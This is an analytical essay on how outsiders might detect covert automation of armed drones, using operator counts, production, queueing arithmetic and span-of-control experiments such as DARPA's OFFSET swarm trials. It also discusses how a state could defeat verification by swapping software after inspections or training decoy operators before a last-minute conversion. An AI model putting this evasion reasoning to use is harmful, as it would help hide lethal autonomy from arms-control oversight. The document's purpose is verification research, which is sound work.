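# Detecting secretly automated military forces from operator training and weapons production

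## What covert automation is and why inspecting the weapon does not reveal it

In covert automation, a state secretly gives weapons the ability to select and attack targets on their own, while declaring that they are under human control. These weapons are uncrewed, mostly drones but also armed boats and ground vehicles. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) estimated that around 40 countries had armed uncrewed aircraft and around 30 produced or developed their own. He wrote that remote human operators still decided what these aircraft attacked. A state could keep operators visibly in control while its engineers prepare software that makes them unnecessary.

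The main attraction of automating drones is probably speed. Altmann notes that a remotely operated drone loses seconds to the communication link and perhaps minutes to human thought, while an onboard computer could react within a fraction of a second. The delay hardly matters against a weak opponent, but against an equal one it can mean losing the target or the drone. An autonomous drone can also keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. A state's reasons for hiding such a capability are more a matter of inference. Announcing it would bring protest, push rivals to build the same thing, and warn them to expect attacks on a scale that human operators could not direct.

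### Who decides during an attack

When an army sends a drone to attack tanks along a road, someone or something has to search the road, notice a shape, follow it, identify it as a tank and not a tractor, choose it from the other shapes in view, and fire. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain, and the name for each kind of weapon depends on how much of it a person carries out.

With a remotely operated weapon, a person makes all the decisions that matter. The drone may take off, land and follow a route by itself, but the operator studies the video, recognises the tank and orders the strike. With a semi-autonomous weapon, software finds, tracks and identifies possible targets, and may rank them, but the weapon fires only after the operator has picked one and given the order. With a human-supervised weapon, software picks the target and attacks it unless the person watching steps in. Phalanx,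 a US system that shoots down incoming missiles at close range, has an automatic mode of this kind. With a fully autonomous weapon, a person switches the machine on, perhaps after setting the area and the type of target, and software then selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each one. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users of such a weapon will probably not know whom or what it will strike, or when and where.

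A supervised weapon therefore counts as autonomous. Its supervisor can veto an attack, but the weapon does not wait for a human decision before attacking. Specialists say a human is "in the loop" when the weapon must wait for that decision, and "on the loop" when the human can only intervene to stop it. A state also automates covertly if it declares that its operators order every strike but secretly fields software that needs only a supervisor.

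The border between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons is blurrier because it depends on what it means to select a target. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons classed a weapon as semi-autonomous if a human operator selected its targets. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for a scientists' group that campaigns for robot arms control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) objected that the directive's definition of selection left open what the operator must do. They asked whether she has to move a cursor onto the image of the target, or can just say "Go" if the screen shows only one group of targets. On the permissive reading, a single keystroke could release a swarm on forty vehicles that nobody had looked at one by one, and the swarm would still count as semi-autonomous. A state could therefore get very close to full autonomy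 while truthfully calling its weapons semi-autonomous.

A group of government experts that meets under a UN weapons treaty has also been working on a definition. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. This included weapons for which a person had set the target's parameters beforehand. The experts changed the text before adopting a final version in September 2026, and Reuters, in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, reported one campaign group's complaint that the final definition was weaker. At a meeting later that month, Russia's delegate wanted to leave the forms and methods of human control to each state, according to a machine transcript of the United Nations'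 *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If that view prevails, each state will largely decide what "under human control" means for its own weapons, and an accusation of covert automation will be harder to prove.

### The legal position

As of late November 2026, no treaty restricts autonomous weapons as such. The general law of armed conflict still applies to them, so an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. The main forum for more specific rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Around 100 countries wanted such rules, and the United States, Russia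 and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The conference gave its expert group two more years, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the group is to recommend in 2028 whether an eventual instrument should be binding. The text that the experts adopted in September is not binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it also lost its references to design and development after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Those references matter here because a state can design covert automation into a weapon long before using it. A state that secretly automates its drones breaks its own word, and possibly the general law of war once it attacks, but it does not break any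 treaty on autonomy.

### Three things a state can hide

Covert automation means hiding that a weapon can attack on its own, even if the state shows the weapon openly and lets everyone count how many it has. A state that hides a weapon's existence or numbers has to conceal physical objects, which need buildings, roads and guards. Hiding autonomy doesn't require concealing any object, so the state can fly the drones in a parade.

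Hiding the size of a drone force also helps to hide its autonomy, because an outsider who does not know how many drones a state has cannot work out how many operators it ought to have. Even when drones are used openly, public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks, as Anews points out.

### The same vehicle in both roles

Arms control would be much easier if states gave up armed uncrewed vehicles altogether. Gubrud and Altmann thought on-site inspection could verify such a ban without much trouble, since a vehicle with no room for a crew is easy to recognise. Altmann adds that the capacity to carry weapons is visible from the outside, in bomb bays, machine guns and mounting points under the wings. Inspectors under Europe's conventional arms treaties checked for such features. But too many armies already own armed drones, and he does not expect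 them to give the drones up. A realistic ban would allow remotely operated weapons and forbid autonomous ones. Inspectors could not tell the two apart by the airframe, because the only difference is whether the control program needs a human command before it attacks.

The size of that difference depends on what the weapon already does. In a semi-autonomous weapon, software already finds, tracks, identifies and ranks targets, and it can control the attack once the operator has given the signal. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that removing the operator could then be as simple as throwing a software switch. A remotely operated weapon would take more work to convert, since it may have no target-recognition software. But if it has good sensors and a general-purpose computer, they expected that conversion might only require installing a new program. They saw a significant risk that states would secretly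 prepare autonomous options for weapons officially under human control, especially for swarms meant to attack an enemy's major weapon systems.

Gubrud and Altmann claimed that it is "virtually impossible" to verify from a weapon's software that it has no autonomous option, and that states would find the attempt far too intrusive. The second claim seems hard to dispute, since the targeting software of a modern weapon is among the last things an army would show a rival. They did not argue for the first claim, but reasons are easy to supply. Inspectors would have to show that a very large program does not contain the forbidden option, which might amount to a few lines or a single setting. Finding target-recognition software would not prove anything either, because a permitted semi-autonomous weapon needs the same software to show its operator what to shoot at.

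Better tools for analysing code might one day weaken that argument, but they would not solve a problem that Altmann added in 2024. Even if inspectors read the whole program and find nothing that lets the weapon attack autonomously, the state can load a modified version that does so soon after they leave. To prevent this, the inspectors would have to seal the software so that nobody could replace it unnoticed, but an army at war wants to update its drones constantly. Altmann also cites the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which judged that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended work on technical means to change that.

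Inspecting the hardware can still rule out automation in some cases. A cheap drone with a camera and a radio but no computer able to process images cannot recognise a tank, whatever program someone loads, and an inspector could in principle confirm this by opening it up. But this check clears only the crudest drones, and the result holds only until someone adds a processor.

Uranium enrichment, the usual model for arms inspection, gives inspectors more to detect than covert automation does. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, but most power reactors need 3 to 5% and a typical bomb design needs about 90%. Here, too, the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But a state needs halls full of them, a supply of electricity and tonnes of uranium, and going from fuel to bomb material takes time. Inspectors can weigh what goes in and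 what comes out, and they can wipe surfaces for particles enriched beyond the declared level. Detection isn't certain, since states have tried to hide enrichment plants, but there is always a plant to find. Copying a file onto ten thousand drones needs no plant and uses up no material that inspectors could weigh, and the state can delete the file before their next visit.

Gubrud and Altmann did expect the work that comes before the file to be visible. A fully autonomous weapon good enough to matter in war would probably need long development and testing in its autonomous mode, and they thought such a large programme would be hard to conceal. I would put less weight on this than they did if the state openly builds semi-autonomous weapons, because it can then test most of the chain, from search to identification, in public under an innocent description.

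Their own remedy is sealed records that would show whether a person had ordered an attack, but these records can help only after the attack. Before a war, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs.

### Indicators, false alarms and base rates

An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely if a state is automating covertly than if it is not. It need not prove anything by itself. Its value as evidence depends on two other quantities, which are easier to explain with a domestic example than a military one.

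Suppose an electricity company wants to find houses where someone secretly grows cannabis under lamps. It cannot look inside, but it can read the meters. Say 90% of growers use an unusually large amount of electricity, and 5% of other households do too, because they have an electric car or a heated pool. High consumption is a strong indicator of growing because it is 18 times as common among growers as among other households. If a household uses that much only because of a heated pool, the indicator is a false alarm.

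The remaining quantity is the base rate, meaning how probable the hidden activity was before anyone read the meter. The rule for combining them is short:

odds after the indicator = odds before × (how often it appears with the activity ÷ how often it appears without it)

If one house in 1,000 is a grow house, the odds before the meter reading are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 18 gives 18 to 999, so a house with a high reading still has less than a 2% chance of being a grow house. If the company has reason to think that one house in ten on a particular street is a grow house, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same reading raises them to 18 to 9, a chance of about 67%.

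A grower who knows about the meters can bypass his own. Similarly, a state that knows what foreign analysts count can train all the operators it would need without automation, and change the software only shortly before use. The base rate is also much harder to estimate for weapons. The company can count past cases, but there is no public record of covertly automated forces, so an analyst has to start from a judgement about the particular state, and two careful analysts may start with very different estimates.

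The candidate indicators for covert automation fall into five families:

- people: how many operators a state trains, compared with how many its declared force would need;
- purchases, such as processors and sensors that a remotely operated drone could do without;
- factories and stocks, especially output that grows much faster than the number of people able to fly the product;
- tests in which vehicles search and attack with few operators or none;
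- behaviour in use.

Altmann names two kinds of behaviour in use that could justify asking a state for its attack records. One is a reaction that seems too fast for a human. The other is a swarm splitting into so many independent groups that controlling them would take an unrealistic number of operators. He mentions this second sign only briefly and means it for the battlefield, but an outsider could also try to compare vehicles with available operators in peacetime, using estimates of a state's drone production and operator training.

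## The argument from missing operators

If a state owned 10,000 armed drones, declared that a person ordered every attack, and had trained only a few dozen people for the job, an outsider would have good reason to doubt the declaration. Written out, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The state intends to fight with a certain number of vehicles in action at once.
2. Keeping that many vehicles under human control takes some minimum number of operators.
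3. Outsiders can count the state's operators, and the count falls well below the minimum.
4. Nothing innocent explains this operator shortfall.
5. Therefore the state intends the vehicles to fight without operators.

The argument works by elimination, so its conclusion is only as certain as the claim that nothing innocent explains the shortage of operators. Armies run short of people for many ordinary reasons, and an analyst has to rule these out with limited information about a foreign army.

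No published study appears to have tested whether operator counts can reveal covert automation. The closest is Altmann's brief remark about swarms on the battlefield. Writers on arms control have mostly considered other measures. Alwardt (2021), in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, considered limits on whole weapons, limits on key components, and rules about where and how armies may use them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a long catalogue of ways to check compliance with AI treaties, lists some that do not involve monitoring AI itself. These include military intelligence gathering, inspections of weapons factories and monitoring of robot production, but not operator counts. Matlack and Gill, in a 2026 paper published by the London School of Economics, call even the question of how armies staff their drones "chronically under-researched".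 For now the argument rests on arithmetic and on evidence gathered for other purposes.

### How many operators a force needs

The minimum comes from a short formula:

operators needed = vehicles in action at once × staffing factor ÷ span of control

Only vehicles in action count, because a drone in storage needs no operator. The staffing factor is the number of people a force must employ to keep one operator's seat filled, allowing for shifts, leave and losses. A seat that must be filled around the clock takes three people on eight-hour shifts, plus more to cover illness and holidays. Even the force can get this number wrong. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Air Force had set staffing levels for its drone units without accounting for all the work they did, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

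The span of control is the number of vehicles one operator can handle at once. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, said that Ukraine's cheap drones usually have one operator each, and that elsewhere several people typically operate a single vehicle, which is a span of less than one. Experimenters have measured much larger spans for some tasks, and the formula's result depends heavily on which figure the analyst picks.

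Suppose a state has 10,000 reusable vehicles and expects to have 1,000 of them in action at any time, while the others are under repair, in transit or in reserve. With a staffing factor of 3 and one vehicle per operator, the force needs 1,000 × 3 ÷ 1 = 3,000 operators. If software does most of the flying and each operator looks after twenty vehicles, it needs 1,000 × 3 ÷ 20 = 150. An analyst who counted 150 operators and assumed that each steered one vehicle would report that 2,850 were missing, although the force had everyone it needed.

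One-way drones need a slightly different calculation, because an operator uses up several in a day. Suppose a state expects to use 1,000,000 of them over 250 days, or 4,000 a day. If each operator makes four flights a day, 1,000 people have to be on duty, and a staffing factor of 2 raises the total to 2,000 operators. The state then owns 500 drones for each operator, even though a person flies every drone by hand. This rate of use is plausible, since it comes to about 120,000 drones a month, and the Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 a month on average in 2025.

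The number of drones per operator is therefore weak evidence of automation by itself. The hand-flown force in the second example has 500 drones for each operator. The force of reusable vehicles has only 67 for each operator at a span of twenty, although software does most of its flying. An analyst has to find out whether the vehicles are reusable before she can interpret a huge ratio.

The uncertainties in her estimate also multiply. If she knows only that the reusable fleet would have 500 to 2,000 vehicles in action, a staffing factor of 2 to 4, and a span of 1 to 20, the fleet could need anywhere from 50 to 8,000 operators. Only a count below 50 would contradict the state's declaration under every combination of these assumptions.

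### The scale the state has in mind

Outsiders can try to estimate how many drones a state has built, but the formula depends on how many the state plans to use at once, or how fast it plans to use them up, which outsiders cannot photograph.

The estimate of missing operators depends on how quickly the state plans to use its drones. If it has a million one-way drones and 2,000 operators, the stock lasts 250 days. To use it all in ten days, the state would need 100,000 flights a day and, with the other numbers unchanged, 50,000 operators. The same observation could therefore mean that no operators are missing or that 48,000 are, and the analyst can't tell from the stockpile how quickly the state plans to use it.

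A state may have ordinary reasons to own far more drones than its operators could fly at once. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that mass production suggests a state expects mass losses, and a state that expects to lose most of its drones will stock replacements. Some of the drones may be for export, in which case their operators will be in another country's army. A government may also buy early because it fears that a blockade would cut off parts.

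An analyst can reduce this uncertainty if she has seen the state's exercises or war plans. Counting launchers may also help, since a state that can launch only 4,000 drones a day cannot use a million in ten days, with or without operators. Without such evidence, her estimate of the shortfall is mostly an estimate of the state's intentions, which she was trying to find out.

### Automated flight and automated attack

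An operator steers the vehicle and decides what it attacks. Automating only the steering can sharply reduce the number of operators a force needs without breaking any promise about human control, because an operator still decides what to attack.

Much work on controlling many aircraft aims to let one person supervise a whole team. *GURU* (2026), a paper partly about teams of uncrewed aircraft, argues that direct control does not scale, since one person cannot keep choosing routes, avoiding collisions and repairing radio links for every aircraft. In its design, people set the mission, handle exceptions and authorise actions instead of piloting continuously, while the aircraft manage their own motion. Some products already on sale divide the work in a similar way. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) describes a counter-drone system from the US company Fortem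 that can act independently once a human approves. Fortem's chief technology officer said that every customer wanted a person in the loop.

If a state has 150 operators for 1,000 vehicles in action, an outsider can conclude at most that the vehicles largely fly themselves. Similarly, Kallenborn thinks it unlikely that each drone has its own operator when hundreds attack together, but he notes that drones following pre-programmed satellite-navigation routes could look much the same.

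Deciding takes time, though, and this puts a floor under the number of people that no autopilot can remove. The people on duty must number at least

attacks per minute × minutes per approval

With a staffing factor of 3, 50 of the 150 operators are on duty at once. If each needs one minute to look at a target and approve the attack, they can approve 50 attacks a minute, and 1,000 vehicles need 20 minutes to attack once each. If the plan is to overwhelm an air defence by having all 1,000 strike within two minutes, the force needs 500 approvals a minute, which requires 500 people on duty and 1,500 operators in total. The 50 people on duty could approve only 100 attacks in those two minutes, so the other 900 vehicles would have to wait, turn back or attack without approval.

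If the same 1,000 vehicles patrol a wide area, and each finds a target only once in 100 minutes, the operators receive about ten requests a minute. Ten people could handle that if the requests came at even intervals, which they would not. A standard result from the theory of telephone exchanges gives the share of requests that find nobody free. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) applies it to remote supervisors of self-driving cars that merge onto a motorway. With k supervisors, and requests that arrive at random, the share that goes unanswered is

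P = (aᵏ/k!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

where a is the number of requests per minute times the average minutes each one takes. For the patrolling drones a is 10. Ten people on duty would then miss about 21% of requests, fifteen would miss under 4%, and eighteen would miss under 1%. With three shifts, eighteen people on duty means 54 operators for the whole force, as long as approving attacks is all they do.

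The same fleet needs 54 people to approve its attacks if the requests are spread out in time and 1,500 if they come all at once, because sharing operators among many vehicles saves the most when requests are spread out. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) calculates how many remote operators driverless taxis need when requests come in batches. For a fleet of 1,000, even batches of 500 required no more operators than vehicles, and smaller batches could require far fewer. A massed attack is harder to staff than anything a taxi company has to plan for, because every vehicle may need an answer within the same two minutes.

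It is therefore more useful to ask about the planned rate of attack than the number of vehicles. A small staff is no cause for suspicion if the state trains it for slow patrols. If the state rehearses massed strikes with the same staff, it has either reduced human approval of the attacks to almost nothing or removed it.

Cutting the time spent on each target to almost nothing may be compatible with the declaration. At five seconds per target, the 50 people on duty could approve 600 attacks a minute and get through all 1,000 vehicles in under two minutes. Gubrud and Altmann proposed a treaty that would forbid such approvals by requiring a commander to hold fire without enough information to tell combatants from civilians independently of the machine's assessment. Someone who has to work from the raw video will usually need much longer than five seconds. But states have not agreed on such a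 standard, so the minimum number of operators depends on how much thought each approval is assumed to require. A very low count may be a sign of careless human control, which is a serious matter, but weapons under such control still do not attack without human approval.

### Counting the people

Operators are a small part of the workforce around a large drone, which makes them hard to pick out. In *Near-Term Risk*, a 2013 discussion of armed robots on the web forum LessWrong, one reader objected that "lethal autonomy" was nowhere near the same thing as "operational autonomy". A drone that chooses its own targets still needs people to fuel, arm, repair and launch it. Another reader cited figures of 100 support personnel for an F-16 fighter, 168 for a Predator drone and 180 for the larger Reaper. A third replied that the drones stay in the air several times longer, so the comparison looks better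 for them per hour flown. By either measure, removing the person who orders the attacks would leave most of these people on the base, so satellite pictures of its car parks and barracks would hardly change.

An analyst must therefore count operators specifically, through training courses, simulators, unit rosters or published budgets. This may work for an air force that trains a few hundred pilots at known schools, but it works much less well for small drones. In Ukraine, according to the Atlantic Council, volunteer organisations have trained many of the pilots, and the defence ministry had certified more than thirty training centres by late 2024. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* adds that the system developed on its own and still has no central management. A foreign analyst who looked only at the armed forces' own schools would miss some of these pilots,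 and could also miss reservists who fly drones in their civilian jobs and contractors who are not on a military payroll.

A shortage of operators may also reflect when a state expects to fight. The Atlantic Council estimates that training an effective drone pilot takes three months or more. A state that expects to be attacked without warning therefore needs its operators now, but one that plans to start the war itself can buy drones years ahead and begin training a few months before. Until then it will have far fewer operators than its drones need, whether or not it has automated anything. A sudden expansion of training would be worrying because it would suggest preparation for war, but if anything it would be evidence against automation.

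The count can also be too high, because a state that wants to hide automation has a reason to exaggerate how many operators it has, and outsiders can't easily examine them. According to Matlack and Gill, Russia is aiming for 1.5 million trained drone operators by 2030. On paper, that many could staff almost any fleet, so an analyst would want to know how many course graduates could fly a combat mission the following week.

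### Innocent shortages

Some real operator shortfalls have nothing to do with covert automation. The US Air Force has published its own for years. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) found that in every year since fiscal 2016, the service had employed fewer drone pilots and sensor operators than it had authorised. It wanted to fill these posts but could not recruit or keep enough people.

The same report mentions that the Air Force paid financial incentives to make drone crews stay. An analyst might learn more from how a state reacts to a shortage of operators than from the size of the shortage. A force that needs its operators will usually complain about the gap, raise pay, shorten courses or fly fewer missions. If a force keeps buying vehicles, leaves its training schools half empty and shows no concern, the innocent explanation becomes harder to believe. This is a suggestion, not an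 established test, and a government that knows foreigners are watching could pay a few bonuses to appear concerned.

Other forces have few operators because their weapons do not need any in flight. Soldiers can give a one-way drone the coordinates of a power station, launch it and turn to the next one. A person has chosen the target, so the drone does not count as autonomous in the sense that matters here, even though nobody steers it or watches its video. A state with a million such drones would need planners and launch crews but perhaps no operators. Before applying the formula, an analyst has to know what share of the stock is for moving targets, such as tanks, rather than fixed ones, because only moving targets require a person or software to search and choose near the end of the flight.

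### Last-minute conversion

All of these difficulties concern a state that really has few operators, but a state that wants to automate covertly can train enough of them.

In the 2013 LessWrong thread, one commenter thought that a state could probably develop autonomous drones in secret but would find it quite hard to hide a large army of them from satellites. Another asked why, and suggested building many ordinary drones and then using them to "upgrade the software at the last minute". The first commenter granted the point but doubted that the gain would justify the diplomatic harm. To this commenter, a fully autonomous Predator did not seem much better than a semi-autonomous one, and a fighter aircraft that benefited from faster reactions would be harder to hide. The original poster imagined a similar scheme, in which a large workforce builds nearly autonomous robots for some other stated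 purpose and a very small group makes the final changes.

The doubt about the gain makes sense for a Predator over a country without air defences, but it is weaker for a large force facing an equal opponent. The state with 10,000 reusable vehicles could train 3,000 operators, enough to keep 1,000 vehicles in action at one operator each, and describe the other 9,000 vehicles as reserves. The formula would then show no missing operators. If the state loaded the new software on the first morning of the war, operators would no longer limit the fleet's use, and every vehicle fit to fly could attack at once. Even a perfect count of operators would have given no warning, because there were enough of them to make the fleet look reasonable before the conversion.

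Hiring operators to hide automation probably wouldn't cost enough to deter a state. Training 3,000 people for three months each takes 750 person-years, and large aircraft require longer courses than small drones. The state must also pay the operators for as long as it maintains the pretence, though they can take over if the software fails. The disguise will get cheaper as automated flight becomes normal. If other armies openly run twenty vehicles per operator, the state can claim the same ratio and needs only 150 operators instead of 3,000.

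Preparing the vehicles may cost more, since each one needs suitable sensors and a processor before new software can make it autonomous. According to an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026), each added layer of autonomy raises a drone's price, until commanders become reluctant to lose it. An extra $100 of electronics in each of a million one-way drones would add $100 million. The state would have to buy those parts before the war, and it would need a reason to put them in drones that people supposedly fly by hand.

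The software also might not work. A force converted at the last minute would still need the long testing that Gubrud and Altmann expected. The state can test beforehand and risk discovery, or it can skip the tests and find out during its opening attack whether 10,000 vehicles will recognise the right targets, avoid hitting its own troops and avoid all attacking the same tank. Simulation and open trials of semi-autonomous versions would reduce the risk, but a government would have to be confident, or desperate, to start a major war with a mode that its army had never used at scale.

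Commanders need preparation as well. Kallenborn writes that a military must fit any autonomous weapon into its doctrine, organisation, training, leadership, personnel and facilities. He suggests using this as background evidence when judging whether a claim of autonomous use is plausible, but warns that it helps only as far as states are open about these matters. The same requirements make it harder for a state to convert its force at the last minute. Officers who have practised with 1,000 vehicles under human control would have to direct ten times as many, assign them areas and types of target, and keep them away from friendly units. If the state trains these officers in advance, more people know the secret and someone may talk. But if it tells only a handful of programmers and generals, most of its commanders will use the new force for the first time in battle.

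## Experiments on how many vehicles one person can control

The examples so far have assumed spans of control between 1 and 20, but researchers have also measured the span in experiments. In one simulator, four aircraft were too many for some operators, while in a US field trial one person controlled a swarm of about 100 small robots. These results differ mostly because the experimenters gave the operators different tasks.

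### Neglect time and interaction time

A drone that can search a road by itself needs its operator only now and then. The number of such drones one operator can handle depends on the neglect time, which is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the operator must attend to it before she can leave it alone again. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich combined the two into a basic estimate of the span of control, which roboticists call fan-out.

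Suppose a drone can search for 90 seconds before it reaches the end of its stretch of road, and the operator then needs 10 seconds to check it and assign the next stretch. The drone takes 10 seconds of her time in every 100, or a tenth of her attention, so she can keep ten of them going:

span of control = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (90 + 10) ÷ 10 = 10

If better software lets the drone search for 190 seconds, the span doubles to 20. Halving the interaction time to 5 seconds instead would raise the span to 19.

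Neglect time is fairly easy to measure. Experimenters can put a robot in a random place, give it a random goal and time how long it keeps making progress. In real use the time is often shorter, because an operator who distrusts the robot steps in before she needs to. Interaction time is harder to measure, because the operator spends most of it thinking, and an observer can't tell whether someone looking at a screen is planning the next move or daydreaming. Olsen and Goodrich suggested estimating it indirectly, by giving the operator a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and measuring how much of it she completes.

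Experimenters can also measure the span directly by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. Olsen and Wood worked on such measurements in *Fan-out*. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit levelled off at about eight robots in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task. They suspected that this number depended heavily on the task, and the 2014 experiments supported them, since some of the tasks showed no plateau.

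The road-searching drones show why performance levels off. If the operator has twenty drones instead of ten, she returns to each one only every 200 seconds. Each drone then searches for 90 seconds and waits for 100, so on average nine are searching at any moment, the same number as with ten drones. An outsider who counts twenty drones in the air therefore can't conclude that one person is controlling twenty effectively.

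Even ten is probably optimistic, because the interaction time grows with the number of vehicles. The operator has to decide which drone to help next, then remember or work out what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich thought this catching up was probably the main limit on how many robots one person could control, however capable the robots were.

### Four aircraft in a simulator

The basic estimate also assumes that every vehicle gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected this by adding the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator:

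span of control = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Without any waiting, this gives ten drones, as before. The number falls to six if each drone waits 8 seconds per cycle, and to four if each waits 20 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell meant the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many vehicles a person would manage.

To see how long vehicles wait in practice, the researchers had twelve people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine of the twelve were officer cadets or serving officers, and none had operated real drones. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, with their targets already assigned. The operators watched for trouble and changed routes or timings when something unexpected happened. In three of the four versions of the display, they also gave the commands to arm and fire. In the fourth, the computer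 armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

The aircraft spent more time waiting for the operator to notice that they needed attention than waiting in queues. These lapses made up 63% of the waiting time when the mission needed few changes, and 72% when it needed many. For instance, operators forgot to arm and fire, leaving an aircraft circling over its target, or let one fly into a defended area.

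When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time, the estimated span fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. It fell by 36% with automatic firing, so operators missed things even when the computer handled most of the tasks. The operators who struggled most had a display that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the mission and did not effectively control even their four aircraft.

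Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. The simulation also compressed an hours-long strike into 30 minutes, which probably made four aircraft harder to handle than in reality. But the general finding that people overlook vehicles is plausible, and it suggests that the basic estimate is too high for vehicles that need individual attention. Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. The operator with ten road-searching drones is busy all the time, and she could control at most seven within that limit.

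### About 100 robots in a mock town

In the simulator, each aircraft had its own route, targets and timetable. An operator could control many more aircraft if each order went to a whole group. If the 90 and 10 seconds applied to groups of ten drones, the operator could handle ten groups, or 100 drones, without working any faster.

Engineers tried this in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. They took swarms of small drones and ground robots to army training sites built to look like towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured how hard the commanders of one swarm worked at the last exercise, in November 2021. They concluded emphatically in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

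The commander sat indoors in a virtual-reality headset and looked at a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander launched the team's prewritten plan in phases and added orders, such as surveying the outside of a building, but did not steer any vehicles. Software could choose which vehicles carried out an order. The vehicles then found their own routes and flew back for new batteries. One day's plan to launch all 91 of the team's physical vehicles at once needed only eight orders, because each order went to several vehicles. The commander's workload tended to rise when vehicles blocked one another and needed new orders, especially if the commander picked individual vehicles instead of leaving the choice to the software.

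Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. They classed 377 of the 12,181 estimates, or about 3%, as overload. Overload was more common on the day of the big launch, when a large group of visitors was watching, and it accounted for 16% of the estimates during their 35-minute visit. The longest unbroken spell of overload came soon afterwards and lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active.

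This is much better evidence than a demonstration, but it comes from only two commanders. Both had helped to develop the system and had been on the project for four years, so a soldier who had only taken a short course might do much worse. Some of the workload figures are also partly guesswork. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues took the visual part of the workload from a model of a different task, although one commander rated visual work as the largest part of the job. Workload estimates also don't measure whether the commanders made good decisions.

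The figure of 100 is also too high to use directly in the operator formula, which counts vehicles in action at the same time. In the main shifts, the team had roughly 80 to 90 physical vehicles and added simulated ones to make up the rest. The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and simulated enemies put many vehicles out of action early, so at any moment much of the swarm was waiting, returning or out of play. Both commanders worked together on the largest deployment, which had 140 physical and 60 simulated vehicles. Other team members changed batteries, watched for accidents and looked after the equipment.

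The system's designers assumed a reliable data link close to the battle, which an enemy would try to jam. Even without an enemy, the network failed so often on one windy day that more than half an hour passed without a takeoff.

Another OFFSET team used the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). Both teams relied on orders to groups, but the number of robots still matters to the operator. In the user study *From One to Many* (2024), people had a higher cognitive load when they worked with larger groups of active robots.

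### Chinese claims of 96 and 200 drones

The largest recent figures come from Chinese state television. On 20 January 2026, the broadcaster CCTV showed a swarm test by the National University of Defense Technology (Asia Society, 2026). The university is affiliated with the Chinese military, and the broadcast claimed that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, cautioned that "controlling" a swarm from one screen typically means supervising it as a mission commander.

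Two months later, on 25 March, Chinese state media presented a swarm system called Atlas. EurAsian Times (2026) describes the presentation as the system's first demonstration of the whole sequence from reconnaissance to strike. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports a claim by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group that one person can control 96 drones. The claim probably refers to Atlas.

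None of this is a measured span of control. A demonstration can show that a system worked once, but the broadcaster decides what to show, so viewers can't tell how many attempts failed, how long the soldier could have kept going, or what he had to decide. Adams and colleagues, by contrast, reported the spells of overload, the crashes and the failed network along with the success. Still, the claim of 200 drones per soldier is not absurd. An American team was already trying for more than 150 in 2021, and a person who only has to launch a plan can launch it for 200 drones almost as easily as for 100.

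The number of drones matters less than how much control the soldier has over them. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the Chinese engineers claimed that their drones could complete a mission together "even with zero signal". A soldier can't approve an attack by a drone he can't reach, so if the claim is true, either someone chooses the targets before launch or the drones choose them on the way.

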